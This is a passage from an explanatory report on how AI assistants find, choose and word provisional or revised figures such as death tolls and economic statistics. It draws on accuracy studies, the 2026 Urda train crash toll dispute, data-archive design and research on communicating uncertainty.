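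In a related test, Qwen3 had to forecast inflation using only what was known in August 2008. Its explanation cited the sharp drop in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

A model might also react to the year 2030 for an unrelated reason. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for different future dates and mostly found much smaller differences, though Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season. None of the three models was a reasoning model, so newer assistants might do better.

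These are mostly tests of forecasting, and recalling an old release is a slightly different task. The closest evidence comes from Crane and colleagues, who asked for first releases and found that the revised value still had about a third of the weight. Naming a date can bring out a newer fact, as it did for officeholders in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. However, it doesn't reliably keep newer facts out, whereas an archive such as ALFRED does.

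### When an assistant doesn't search

An assistant that can search may still give outdated information if it relies on its training data instead. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture hadn't happened. *Wired* called this expected behaviour, because the model's training data ended in September 2024.

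The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Two days after the raid, it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed ChatGPT's inconsistency in deciding when to search.

Searching costs money and slows down the answer, so companies use automatic systems to decide which questions need a search. The companies don't disclose how these systems work. A spokesperson for Perplexity told *Wired* that the company's system had flagged a question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it.

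Perplexity's answer correctly described Maduro as still president "as of late 2025". But it also suggested that reports of his capture came from misinformation, so the date did little to warn the user that the answer might be outdated.

Developers also give their assistants different instructions about time. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants from several companies, of which only Anthropic and xAI published their default system prompts. Anthropic told Claude to mention that its answer might be outdated and to direct the user to web search. xAI told Grok that its knowledge was "continuously updated", with no strict cutoff. The researchers don't claim that these instructions explain how accurate either assistant was.

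A user who has seen the news will notice when an assistant denies a famous event, but few would notice if it still gave the Venezuelan earthquake toll as 6,125 three weeks after the government had raised that figure.

### What a search brings back

An assistant that searches may still find an old number. Search engines rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them, and a report from the first day of a disaster has had the longest time to collect links. A website can also reprint an agency report without its original date, or put a new date on old numbers, as PAHO seems to have done in September. Even pages from the same day can give different figures, as on 25 June, when Venezuelan officials gave four different tolls.

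Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, ran the most detailed test so far of assistants that search for news. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they had a language model write 150 new multiple-choice questions about specific details, such as a figure or a place, in articles from six regional BBC News services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Six assistants answered the questions the same day with search switched on, giving 12,600 answers.

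Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6 percent right, followed by Grok 4 with 95.0 and Gemini 3 Pro with 93.7. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 90.4, GPT-5 85.0 and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok means little.

Search accounted for most of the difference in scores. On the questions from the US and Canada service, the assistants scored 89 to 97 percent with search (excluding GPT-4o mini) and 51 to 61 percent without it. Random guessing would score 20 percent.

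Giving the assistants five answer options also raised their accuracy. On a separate day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and average accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 71 percent without them. People who ask an assistant for a death toll don't give it a list of answers, so the lower score is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 percent of them, the assistant had found nothing relevant enough. In another 33 percent, it had answered from a page on the right subject but with different details. The models attributed only 1.8 percent to confusion about time, but Suzgun and colleagues think this figure is too low, because errors from using a page from the wrong date were often counted in the category for different details.

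One wrong answer seems to have come from an outdated figure. BBC Arabic reported that the authorities had evacuated about 180,000 people from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods in late January. GPT-5 found two pages with a figure of 50,000, probably from earlier in the evacuation. Since 50,000 wasn't among the options, it chose 10,000.

In another case, Gemini 3 Pro had to say how much US tariffs had raised in the previous year. It found totals of $264 billion and $287 billion, a yearly rate of $240 billion, and a figure of $320 billion that appeared both as a total up to November and as a yearly rate. It chose $320 billion, partly because that number matched one of the answer options. The BBC had reported $240 billion.

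According to Suzgun and colleagues, assistants that found the right source almost always took the right answer from it. In the IMF test described earlier, giving ChatGPT the right publication didn't help, but that test required eight years of growth rates for each of seven economies, while each question in the Stanford study required only one detail. Copying many numbers from a table gives an assistant more chances to make a mistake.

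### One article as the answer key

A score of 95.6 percent shows that an assistant can find a detail the BBC published that day. It doesn't measure how the assistant handles revisions, because the researchers graded each answer against one article and did not repeat the question after the figure changed.

An assistant would have lost a mark for giving a newer number than the BBC's and gained one for repeating a preliminary number as if it were settled. Answer keys can also become outdated, which is a problem for anyone reusing such questions.

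The article used as the answer key could also be wrong. The BBC reported that 125 million people had watched Bad Bunny's half-time show at the Super Bowl. Gemini 3 Pro answered 135 million, a number from early headlines, and the researchers marked it wrong. Its search results also included 124.9 million for the game and 128.2 million for the half-time show, both credited to the ratings company Nielsen. The BBC may have given the audience for the game instead of the show, in which case both the assistant and the answer key were wrong.

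### Questions with a small mistake in them

Suzgun and colleagues also changed one detail in some questions so that the premise was false. One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, but the description that matched the BBC's article was of the nine people who had died. The researchers added a sixth option for when none of the others was right. Four assistants each answered 100 of these questions. One of the scores below comes from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

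| Assistant | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The four had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions from the same days. GPT-5's 19 percent is close to what random guessing would give with six options. Noticing the mistake and finding the right answer were partly separate skills, since Grok often found the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

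People who ask about changing figures often have an old number in mind. Someone might ask why the US gained 139,000 jobs in May 2025, which was a reasonable question in June of that year but rested on a false premise by August. The Stanford team invented false details rather than using outdated ones, so its results may not apply exactly to old figures. An outdated number could be harder to catch because a search will find reputable pages that confirm it.

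### Why the error rates differ so much

Other tests of assistants on news have found far more errors. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, problems with sources in 31 percent, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20 percent. Suzgun and colleagues quote 51 percent for this audit, but that figure appears to come from an earlier study that the BBC did alone.

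The company Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions before the US midterm elections. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error.

| Test | What the graders judged | Share that failed |
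|---|---|---|
| Stanford, best assistant | one detail, with five options | 4% |
| Stanford, all assistants | one detail, without options | 29–30% |
| EBU and BBC | a whole answer, for any significant problem | 45% |
| Forum AI, elections | a whole answer, for factual errors | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, elections | a whole answer, for accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Much of the difference comes from what counts as a failure. An answer with every number right can still fail for bias or a poor source, neither of which the Stanford team graded.

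The length of the answer matters too. If an assistant gets each fact right with probability $p$, and an answer contains $n$ facts whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - p^n$$

With $p = 0.956$ and $n = 10$, this comes to 36 percent. The match with Forum AI's figure is a coincidence, because the two tests used different questions and graders. But the calculation shows that an assistant can be right about 96 percent of single facts and still make a mistake in more than a third of its longer answers.

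The tests also differ in subject, date and models, and the EBU's assistants were older than those in the other two. None of them measured how often assistants give outdated figures. The EBU and BBC came closest, but they counted outdated information together with other inaccuracies.

### Losing the words around a number

An assistant may find the latest figure on the producer's own page and still mislead by leaving out its qualifiers. If it shortens "At least 164 people have died, according to preliminary figures" to "164 people died", it presents a preliminary minimum as a final count.

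In the Stanford audit, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 23 of the 1,497 wrong answers, or 1.5 percent, to a dropped or misapplied qualifier, such as treating a proposed law as an enacted one. Assistants may drop qualifiers more often than this suggests, because the researchers sorted only wrong answers, and an assistant that chose the right number got full marks whether or not it could identify the number as preliminary.

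The questions may be better evidence, because Gemini 3 Flash sometimes dropped a qualifier when it wrote them from BBC articles. "More than 34%" became an option of exactly 34 percent. The BBC reported that a television series cost "less than C$5m" per episode, but the answer key gave C$5m. The researchers found such cases when they checked the questions by hand but didn't report how many.

The best measurements come from summaries of scientific research. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models for conclusions broader than those in the original texts, such as "the drug helps patients" where the original said "the drug helped these patients". Three of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, did this in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Summaries by language models were nearly five times as likely as summaries by people to contain such broad claims,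 and asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

Leaving out "in this study" is similar but not identical to leaving out "so far". Nobody seems to have counted how often assistants drop "preliminary" or "at least" from a figure that is still being revised. The rate could be lower than in science summaries, because "at least" is right next to the number, or higher, because people who ask for a number often want a very short answer.

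Sometimes an assistant leaves out the uncertainty because someone told it to give a single number. In early versions of the *Total Recall?* experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 often gave a range or no answer at all. Crane and colleagues then instructed it to give one number every time, and had a second model extract that number without the reasoning around it. This made sense for a statistical study, but a developer who wants one figure to display in large type above the answer makes the same demand, and the assistant then can't qualify the figure with words like "at least".

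## How to choose which figure to report

When an assistant searches for a figure that is still being revised, it usually finds several versions and has to choose between them. The most recent page may not give the number from the most recent release, so "use the latest" is not a sufficient rule.

### Seven steps

A careful choice takes seven steps:

1. Decide whether the user wants the best current value, the first release, or the value that people knew on some past date.
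2. Collect the candidate figures, with the reference period and release time of each.
3. Discard any figure whose scope differs from what the user asked about.
4. Trace each remaining figure to its producer, and count all copies of one release as a single candidate.
5. Take the producer's latest version. For a question about the past, take the first version, or the latest one that existed on the date in question.
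6. If independent producers still disagree, report both figures and name the producer of each.
7. If no source for the figure has a date, tell the user so.

The BLS's estimates for May 2025 show why the first step matters. An investor who wants to know why share prices moved on 6 June 2025 needs the first release, a gain of 139,000 jobs. Someone judging the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decision of 30 July needs 144,000, which was the estimate until the BLS cut it to 19,000 two days later. Someone who wants to know how the job market was really doing needs the BLS's current value, which may no longer be 19,000. If the question doesn't make clear which figure is needed, the current value is a sensible default.

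Skipping the second and third steps can leave an error that nobody can diagnose. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked GPT-5 how many children were among the nine people killed in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BBC had reported six. GPT-5 answered five and cited the magazine *People*. Five could have been an earlier count, or a correct count of a smaller group, such as the children who died in one building. The answer included neither a date nor a scope, so a reader couldn't tell which.

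The fourth step requires more than a link to the producer's website. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of how assistants cite sources, describes an answer in which GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with COVID-19 did not die, and cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC page doesn't contain that number. It gives estimates of 921,000 deaths and 146.6 million infections, or 0.6 percent, so GPT-5's arithmetic was right. But because the CDC never published the 99.4 percent figure, it would have no reason to correct it if its estimate of infections changed.

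In the sixth step, two producers count as independent only if each did its own counting. PAHO and OCHA probably weren't independent on the Venezuelan toll, so an assistant should have used the government's latest release instead.

### The train collision near Urda

On the morning of 28 October 2026, a high-speed train hit the back of a stationary train near Urda, in Spain's Castilla-La Mancha region. The regional broadcaster's article, *Se eleva a 68 los fallecidos en el accidente de tren* (Palomo Gómez, 2026), first appeared at 10:37. By 16:42 its headline gave a toll of 68, a figure from the region's president, Emiliano García-Page. The page's description, a short text supplied for search engines, still gave the official toll as ten. A search engine could therefore have shown both numbers in one result.

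The next morning the regional government confirmed 69 deaths, including a further death in hospital, according to Cuadernos Manchegos' *Castilla-La Mancha confirma 69 fallecidos y mantiene 50 hospitalizados tras la catástrofe* (2026). At about 17:00 Spain's independent accident investigator, AITAT, published a toll of 74 on the transport ministry's website. Xinhua's *Death toll of Spain train collision revised to 69* (2026) reports that AITAT later corrected this to 69.

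News organisations had already copied the death toll of 74. It was in the headlines of El Salto's *Aumenta a 74 el número de víctimas mortales tras el accidente ferroviario* (2026) and Barrionuevo's *Ascienden a 74 los fallecidos en el accidente ferroviario de Urda* (2026). The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва repeated it from a Spanish newspaper in a report titled *El País*. The Greek news site Enikos reported the correction in *Ισπανία* (2026) about an hour before the American broadcaster ABC News published *Death toll climbs to 74 as Spanish officials probe high-speed train crash* (2026).

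| Spanish time, 29 October 2026 | Deaths reported | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| 11:11 | 69 | Cuadernos Manchegos |
| 17:34 | 74 | El Salto |
| 17:45 | 74 | Barrionuevo |
| 18:28 | 74 | Говорит Москва |
| 19:29 | 69 | Enikos |
| 20:36 | 74 | ABC News |

Suppose someone asked an assistant at nine that evening how many people had died. The user wants the current value. A search could find death tolls of 10, 68, 69 and 74, along with several figures for other things. ABC News reported that families had filed 67 reports of missing relatives, officials were still identifying 52 bodies, and hospitals had initially admitted 110 people. The third step removes the figures that aren't death tolls.

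Release times are hard to collect reliably. Diario Jaén's *La Autoridad de Investigación de Accidentes mantiene en 69 los fallecidos* (2026) reports AITAT's correction, which came after 17:00, but the time printed on the article is 10:48. The article may be a rewritten version of a morning one, or the time may mean 10:48 p.m. A program that read it as a morning time would place the correction before the mistake.

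The figure of 74 is also hard to trace because the outlets credited different bodies. Xinhua named AITAT, and ABC News named the Interior Ministry. laSexta's *Iñaki López, sobre la confusión con las cifras de muertos* (2026) named the CIAF, the rail accident commission whose work AITAT has taken over. Readers could therefore think that three institutions had each produced the number. ABC News also took its hospital figures from García-Page, who had announced 69 deaths that same day, so its article seems to combine an injury count from one source with a death toll from another.

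An assistant that went back to the producers at nine o'clock would have found that the regional government and, after the correction, AITAT both gave a toll of 69. Xinhua, citing a report by the national broadcaster RTVE based on ministry sources, adds that the region is the official source of the toll. The assistant should therefore have reported 69, and later reports give the same figure. *All 69 victims of last week's train crash in central Spain identified* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the authorities had identified all the victims by 3 November, and *One month since the Urda tragedy* (Bustos, 2026) gives the same toll a month after the crash.

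At 17:45 the same steps would have given a less clear answer. The region's figure was 69 and AITAT's was 74, and an outsider couldn't easily have known whether AITAT had done its own count. Under the sixth step, the assistant would have reported both figures and said who gave each. That seems fair, since the user would at least have seen that the 74 was in doubt.

The procedure works least well on the first morning. The regional broadcaster kept to the official ten while other media reported more, and by the afternoon the official toll was 68. An assistant that accepted only the producer's figure would have reported far too low a toll for hours. Official counts are usually the best verified but often the slowest, so in the first hours of a disaster an assistant could reasonably add that news organisations are reporting more deaths than the authorities have confirmed.

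### Newest, highest and most common

Three simpler rules are tempting, and each would have given 74 at some point on 29 October.

Choosing the figure on the newest page would have failed at 20:36, when ABC News published the old toll after others had reported the correction. A program could also mix up the figures on that page, because it links to an earlier ABC story with "at least 69" in its headline and "10-killed" still in its web address. Limiting the rule to official releases doesn't fix it, because AITAT's 74 was the newest official figure when it appeared.

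Choosing the highest number can work for a disaster because tolls usually rise. In Venezuela, this rule would have picked the latest of the government's own releases at every stage. At Urda, it gives 74 and will keep doing so as long as the mistaken articles stay online, even if enough pages carry the correction for the other two rules to give the right figure.

A majority vote among sources fails because sources that copy each other aren't independent. At 18:30 a program might have found that El Salto, Barrionuevo, the Moscow station and the newspaper that station quoted all reported 74, while Cuadernos Manchegos reported a different figure. It would have chosen 74 by four votes to one, although all four probably got the number from one entry on one website. The vote measures how far a number has spread, and a dramatic new toll spreads furthest in the hour after it comes out.

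### Records with two dates

An assistant could choose almost mechanically if every figure came as a record with two dates, one for the reference period and one for the release. Take one producer and one scope, and write $v(r,t)$ for the value released at time $t$ for reference period $r$. The value that people knew on date $d$ is

$$V(r,d) = v(r,t^*), \qquad t^* = \max\{t : t \le d\}$$

The figure as of date $d$ is the latest release that was already out on that date. If $d$ is today, this is the current value, and if $d$ is the day of the first release, it is the first release. For the homes finished in July 2026 in the invented country, $d$ = 1 October gives 4,300, because the office didn't publish the revised figure of 4,150 until two weeks later.

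The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED archive works this way. A query for the US unemployment rate in January 1990, as people knew it on 2 February 1990, has these settings:

```
series_id          UNRATE
observation_start  1990-01-01
observation_end    1990-01-01
realtime_start     1990-02-02
realtime_end       1990-02-02
```

The "observation" dates select the reference period and the "realtime" dates select the vintage. The result is one value:

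```
date 1990-01-01    value 5.3
```

A program that never sets the real-time dates will get current values even when the question is about what people knew in 1990.

An archive like this handles the second and fifth steps, but not the first or third. A person or a model still has to work out which date the user means, and whether the user wants the unemployment rate or the number of unemployed people. Death tolls rarely have such an archive. AITAT's figure of 74 is now found mostly in other people's articles, where nothing distinguishes it from any other toll.

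### Provisional, estimated and revised

Many agencies publish only the current vintage, but attach a flag to each value. SDMX, a standard format for exchanging data between statistical agencies and international organisations, has a field for the status of each observation, with codes such as P for provisional and E for estimated. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, uses similar letters in its tables, including *p* for provisional, *e* for estimated and *r* for revised. In one of its download formats, a provisional growth rate of 0.3 percent appears as "0.3 p".

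Software can easily lose these letters. A programmer drawing a chart needs numbers, and the quickest way to turn "0.3 p" into one is to delete everything after the space. In another Eurostat format, the values and the flags are in separate lists, and a program that reads only the values will run without error.

A flag also contains less information than a vintage. An *r* means the value has changed but doesn't show what it was before or when it changed, and a *p* means a change is expected but doesn't show how large it might be.

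The absence of a preliminary flag is weak evidence that a figure is final. The BLS flags its two most recent months of payroll estimates as preliminary and removes the flag at the third estimate. In the release of 4 December 2026, October and November have the flag and September doesn't. The benchmark revision in February 2027 will probably change all three, so an assistant that treated the September figure as final would probably be wrong.

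### Direct connections to agencies

Some agencies now let assistants query their data directly, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting language models to outside services. The US Census Bureau has published MCP software for its data service, and India's statistics ministry has released a trial version for some of its main series. The IMF's StatGPT provides similar access to the IMF's databases. Google offers an MCP connection to Data Commons, a collection of public statistics from many agencies. Google doesn't compile those figures, so an assistant that uses the connection still has to identify who produced them.

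A direct connection to an agency's data service handles most of the collecting and tracing, but it is unclear how reliably these connections pass on status flags. A connection can only deliver what the data service returns, and its designers may cut fields to shorten the reply for the language model. StatGPT is well placed to pass on the flags because the IMF distributes its data in SDMX, which has a place for them.

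Anyone choosing a data connection can test it by requesting a figure that the agency's website marks as provisional and checking whether the response includes that mark. They can also request an earlier vintage of the figure, because a service that holds only current values can't answer questions about what people knew in the past, even if it flags provisional figures correctly.

### How models handle sources that disagree

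Most questions still go through ordinary web search, where the assistant itself has to sort out the disagreement. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues tested how well language models do this. They collected 458 questions and retrieved about nine web pages for each. Trained annotators then decided whether the pages for each question differed and, if so, why. The researchers also defined how a good answer should treat each kind of difference.

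The scores below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. They show how often its answers treated the sources as the researchers expected, first with an ordinary prompt and then after the researchers told it what kind of difference there was between the sources.

| How the sources relate | Questions | Expected answer | Ordinary prompt | Told the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | One direct answer | 78% | 90% |
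| They cover different, compatible things | 115 | Combine them | 83% | 95% |
| Opinions or research findings conflict | 115 | Present the sides neutrally | 36% | 88% |
| Some are outdated or false | 67 | Give the current, reliable answer | 74% | 80% |

These categories roughly match the procedure. Compatible answers about different things differ in scope, and outdated pages differ in release time. Disagreement between two producers who each did their own count resembles the third row, where Gemini did badly unless someone told it which category it was dealing with. Its usual mistake was to present only one side or heavily favour one.

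The extra information helped least with outdated pages, the case most relevant to figures that are still being revised. The rise from 74 to 80 percent amounts to about four questions, and a fifth of the answers still failed. Missing the right number doesn't seem to be the cause, since Gemini included the correct answer 91 percent of the time across all the questions with a single correct answer. It often went wrong by hedging or by listing several answers as if they conflicted.

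One test question was how many people have visited the International Space Station. A poor answer gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources gave over 260. A good answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified 258 as an older figure. Mentioning an old number is harmless, and often useful, if the reader can see that it is old.

Without help, the models identified the kind of difference in only 53 to 65 percent of cases. Asking a model to name the kind before answering raised the share of well-handled answers by 9 points on average across six model setups. Telling it the correct kind raised the share by 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all the answers, including its own, though its grades matched human judgments 89 percent of the time on a sample of 100. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) examines whether identifying the kind of difference requires a large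 language model.

Classifying the disagreement wouldn't have been enough at Urda. A model that classed it as outdated information might have preferred the newest page, ABC's, which gave 74. If the model had classed it as false information, it would still have had to work out which number was false. Cattan and colleagues also found only five questions with false information, so we can learn little from their test about figures that an official body publishes and then withdraws.

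### Declining to answer from memory

An assistant without a dated source could decline to give a number, as the seventh step allows, but it first has to notice that its memory is unreliable. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose ABCA, a method that first appeared in November 2025. It asks a model the same question from several angles, called aspects, and compares the answers. For example, models tend to name the fictional Quasimodo as the bell ringer of Notre Dame, but they may recall real bell ringers if the prompt sets a historical context, so the question has no single answer.

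In ABCA, two copies of the model first agree on a set of aspects and on how relevant each is. The model then answers several times under each aspect, and the method estimates how reliable those answers are. Relevance times reliability gives aspect $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$. The method also turns each aspect's best answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between that vector and the weighted average of all of them, the overall disagreement is

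$$D = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

Suppose two answers are at right angles. With equal weights, each is 45 degrees from the average, so $D$ is 45 degrees. If one has three times the weight of the other, $D$ falls to about 32 degrees. When $D$ exceeds a set limit, the model explains the conflict instead of giving a definite answer. If the answers agree on something close to "I don't know", the model replies that it lacks the knowledge.

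The results depend heavily on the test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 with the ABCA method correctly declined 96 percent of the questions that have no definite answer, compared with 56 percent for the best of seven other methods, and still got 91 percent of the answerable ones right. News about figures that are still being revised seems much closer to AVeriTeC, which consists of real claims that fact-checkers have examined. On that test, GPT-4.1 with ABCA recognised only 38.5 percent of the cases where the evidence was missing or contradictory, compared with 37.2 percent for the best other method.

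Numbers may be an especially hard case because "69 people died" and "74 people died" differ only in the figure, so their vectors could be close together and $D$ could stay below the limit. Aspects such as "the first release" and "the revised value" might also be hard to separate, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 blended the two when Crane and colleagues asked for each one.

ABCA also examines only what the model learned in training, so it can't detect that a producer has since issued a new figure. For an assistant that can search, such a method is probably more useful for deciding when to look something up. The assistant should always search for a death toll or a vote count from the past week, even if its memory is consistent.

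## How to word the figure, its date and its uncertainty

Once an assistant has chosen a figure, it has to decide what else to tell the user about it. If a user asks how many new homes builders finished in the invented country in July 2026 and the assistant replies only "4,000", the user can't tell who counted the homes, when they counted them, or whether more reports were still to come.

### The parts of an answer

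An answer about a provisional figure can contain up to seven pieces of information. The country and the range in this table are fictional.

| Part | Example | When to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 4,000 | Always |
| As-of statement | on 14 August | Always |
| Producer | the statistics office | Always |
| Scope | newly built homes | Always, though one word may be enough |
| Likely direction of change | late reports will probably raise it | When one direction is much more likely |
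| Range | probably between 3,900 and 4,400 | When a revision could change the user's conclusion |
| Next release date | an update is due on 15 September | When the user could wait for it |

Every answer should include the figure's value, date, producer and scope, because together they identify it. Adding the date, producer and scope to "4,000 homes" takes only ten more words, as in "4,000 newly built homes, according to the statistics office on 14 August".

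The faster a figure is changing, the more exact its date should be. A day is enough for a monthly statistic. For the Venezuelan earthquakes, "as of 25 June" could have meant any toll from 32 to about 235, so an answer that day needed a time as well.

An assistant should give a range when a revision could change the answer to the user's question. If a user asks whether the US lost jobs in November, the answer needs a range because an ordinary revision could turn the reported loss into a gain. The range is unnecessary if the user asks only what the BLS announced on 4 December about November's jobs, since no revision will change what it announced that day.

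The range also needs a source, such as the figure's producer or a published record of past revisions. If a language model makes up a plausible range, both ends of it are numbers that nobody has published.

The assistant should briefly say which way a figure is likely to change when the evidence is strong, as with the first death tolls after an earthquake. It should usually leave this out for a jobs figure, because the average revision can change direction from one year to the next. For a vote count, it would need to know which ballots remain before suggesting a direction. The next release date matters most when it is close and the stakes are high. Someone finalising a budget, for example, might wait three days for a better figure.

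### What ranges and vague warnings do to trust

Producers of figures often worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the UK. A second version added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third said instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

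Across the three topics, the vague warning lowered average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. With the range, average trust was 4.31, which was not significantly different from trust in the estimate alone.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries in the spring of 2020. Everyone read that about 17 percent of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw "(range between 10% and 34%)", and others saw a vague warning.

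The table compares each kind of wording with giving no warning. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| | Range, four experiments | Vague warning, four experiments | Range, 12 countries | Vague warning, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
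| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Ranges slightly lowered trust in the number, but their effects on trust in the source were too small to distinguish from chance. Vague warnings lowered trust in both. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because a reader who learns that the true share could be 10 or 34 percent should rely less on a figure of 17 percent.

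The evidence about trust in the source is less consistent. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, 2,309 people in the UK read about daily COVID-19 deaths, and the vague warning reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. Neither of the team's studies found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. The reasons to give a range are therefore that it is more accurate and has little downside.

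Small differences in format can affect how much people trust a figure. In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues compared eight ways of reporting that UK unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "(range between 17,000 and 215,000)" barely changed trust in the number. Adding "(±99,000)", which means the same thing, lowered trust, as did giving the range without the 116,000. A later experiment on migration figures found no significant loss of trust from the ± sign, but giving a central figure followed by both ends of the range seems safest.

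People also find it hard to judge how wide a range is. When the researchers halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, the change made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Few readers know whether an uncertainty of 142,000 people is large for an unemployment figure. An assistant can help by explaining what the range implies.

The most realistic test took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. These readers already rated the statisticians above five out of seven for trust, so a more suspicious audience might react differently.

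### What people understand about a GDP estimate

Adding a range to a figure can fail to help people understand it, even when it doesn't reduce their trust. In *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, Galvão and Mitchell (2022) tested understanding among 3,045 UK adults in November 2018 and 4,201 in August 2020. The 2018 group read that GDP had grown by 1.5 percent over the year, and the 2020 group that it had fallen by 21.7 percent.

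One group in each year saw only the official estimate. Others saw the estimate with the word "about", or with "about" and a sentence explaining that the estimate was likely to be revised as updated information became available. Three more groups saw that sentence with a picture and an explanation of how far the figure might move. The first picture was a line marking a 60 percent interval, a range with a 6 in 10 chance of containing the revised figure. The second was a density strip, a bar shaded darkest where the revised figure was most likely to be. The third was a bell curve.

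The researchers then asked how likely it was that the estimate was exactly right, on a scale from 1 (exceptionally unlikely) to 7 (virtually certain). They also asked for the chance that GDP had fallen by between 21.4 and 22.0 percent. Past revisions put that chance at about 30 percent, which was one of seven possible answers. These are the results for 2020:

| What people saw | Certainty that the estimate was exactly right | Chose 30 percent |
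|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.58 | 10% |
| "About" | 4.56 | 12% |
| "Likely to be revised" | 4.27 | 14% |
| 60 percent interval | 4.17 | 17% |
| Density strip | 4.28 | 13% |
| Bell curve | 4.25 | 17% |

The word "about" had almost no effect. The interval and the bell curve worked best, but only one in six people who saw them chose the right answer. Random guessing would have been right about one time in seven.

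The pictures did help people who had imagined far too much uncertainty. In 2020, people who saw only the estimate said, on average, that values across a range of 12 percentage points would not surprise them. Among those who also saw the interval, the average range was 8.5 points. Past revisions would have justified a range of about three points.

Galvão and Mitchell conclude that none of the formats harmed trust in the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the figure. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked about trust before showing anyone the estimate. Afterwards they asked why the ONS revises GDP, and between a fifth and a quarter of people who had seen the estimate alone blamed vested interests. No format changed that share significantly.

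The numerical formats mainly helped people who knew what GDP was, had heard of the ONS and trusted it. Among everyone else, the purely verbal notes made estimates of the uncertainty worse. An assistant can't assume one sentence will work equally well for every user, but unlike a press release, it can explain more when asked.

When no range is available, "likely to be revised as updated information becomes available" is probably a better warning than "could be somewhat higher or lower". It gives the reader a reason for the change, and Galvão and Mitchell found no sign that it made people suspect the ONS. Neither team compared the two sentences directly.

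### How people read an assistant's hedges

Unlike people talking to an assistant, participants in these experiments read one fixed news text about an official figure, couldn't ask questions about it, and rated it straight away. Someone who asks an assistant for a death toll could also doubt either the government's count or the assistant's report of it. "Probably 6,509 people died" doesn't make clear which is uncertain.

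In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what an AI's "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to.

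A single confidence score works especially badly for provisional figures, because it can't show both how sure an assistant is that a figure was reported and how sure it is that the figure is accurate. On 24 August, an assistant could have been almost certain that Venezuela's government had reported 6,509 deaths and also fairly sure that the true number was higher.

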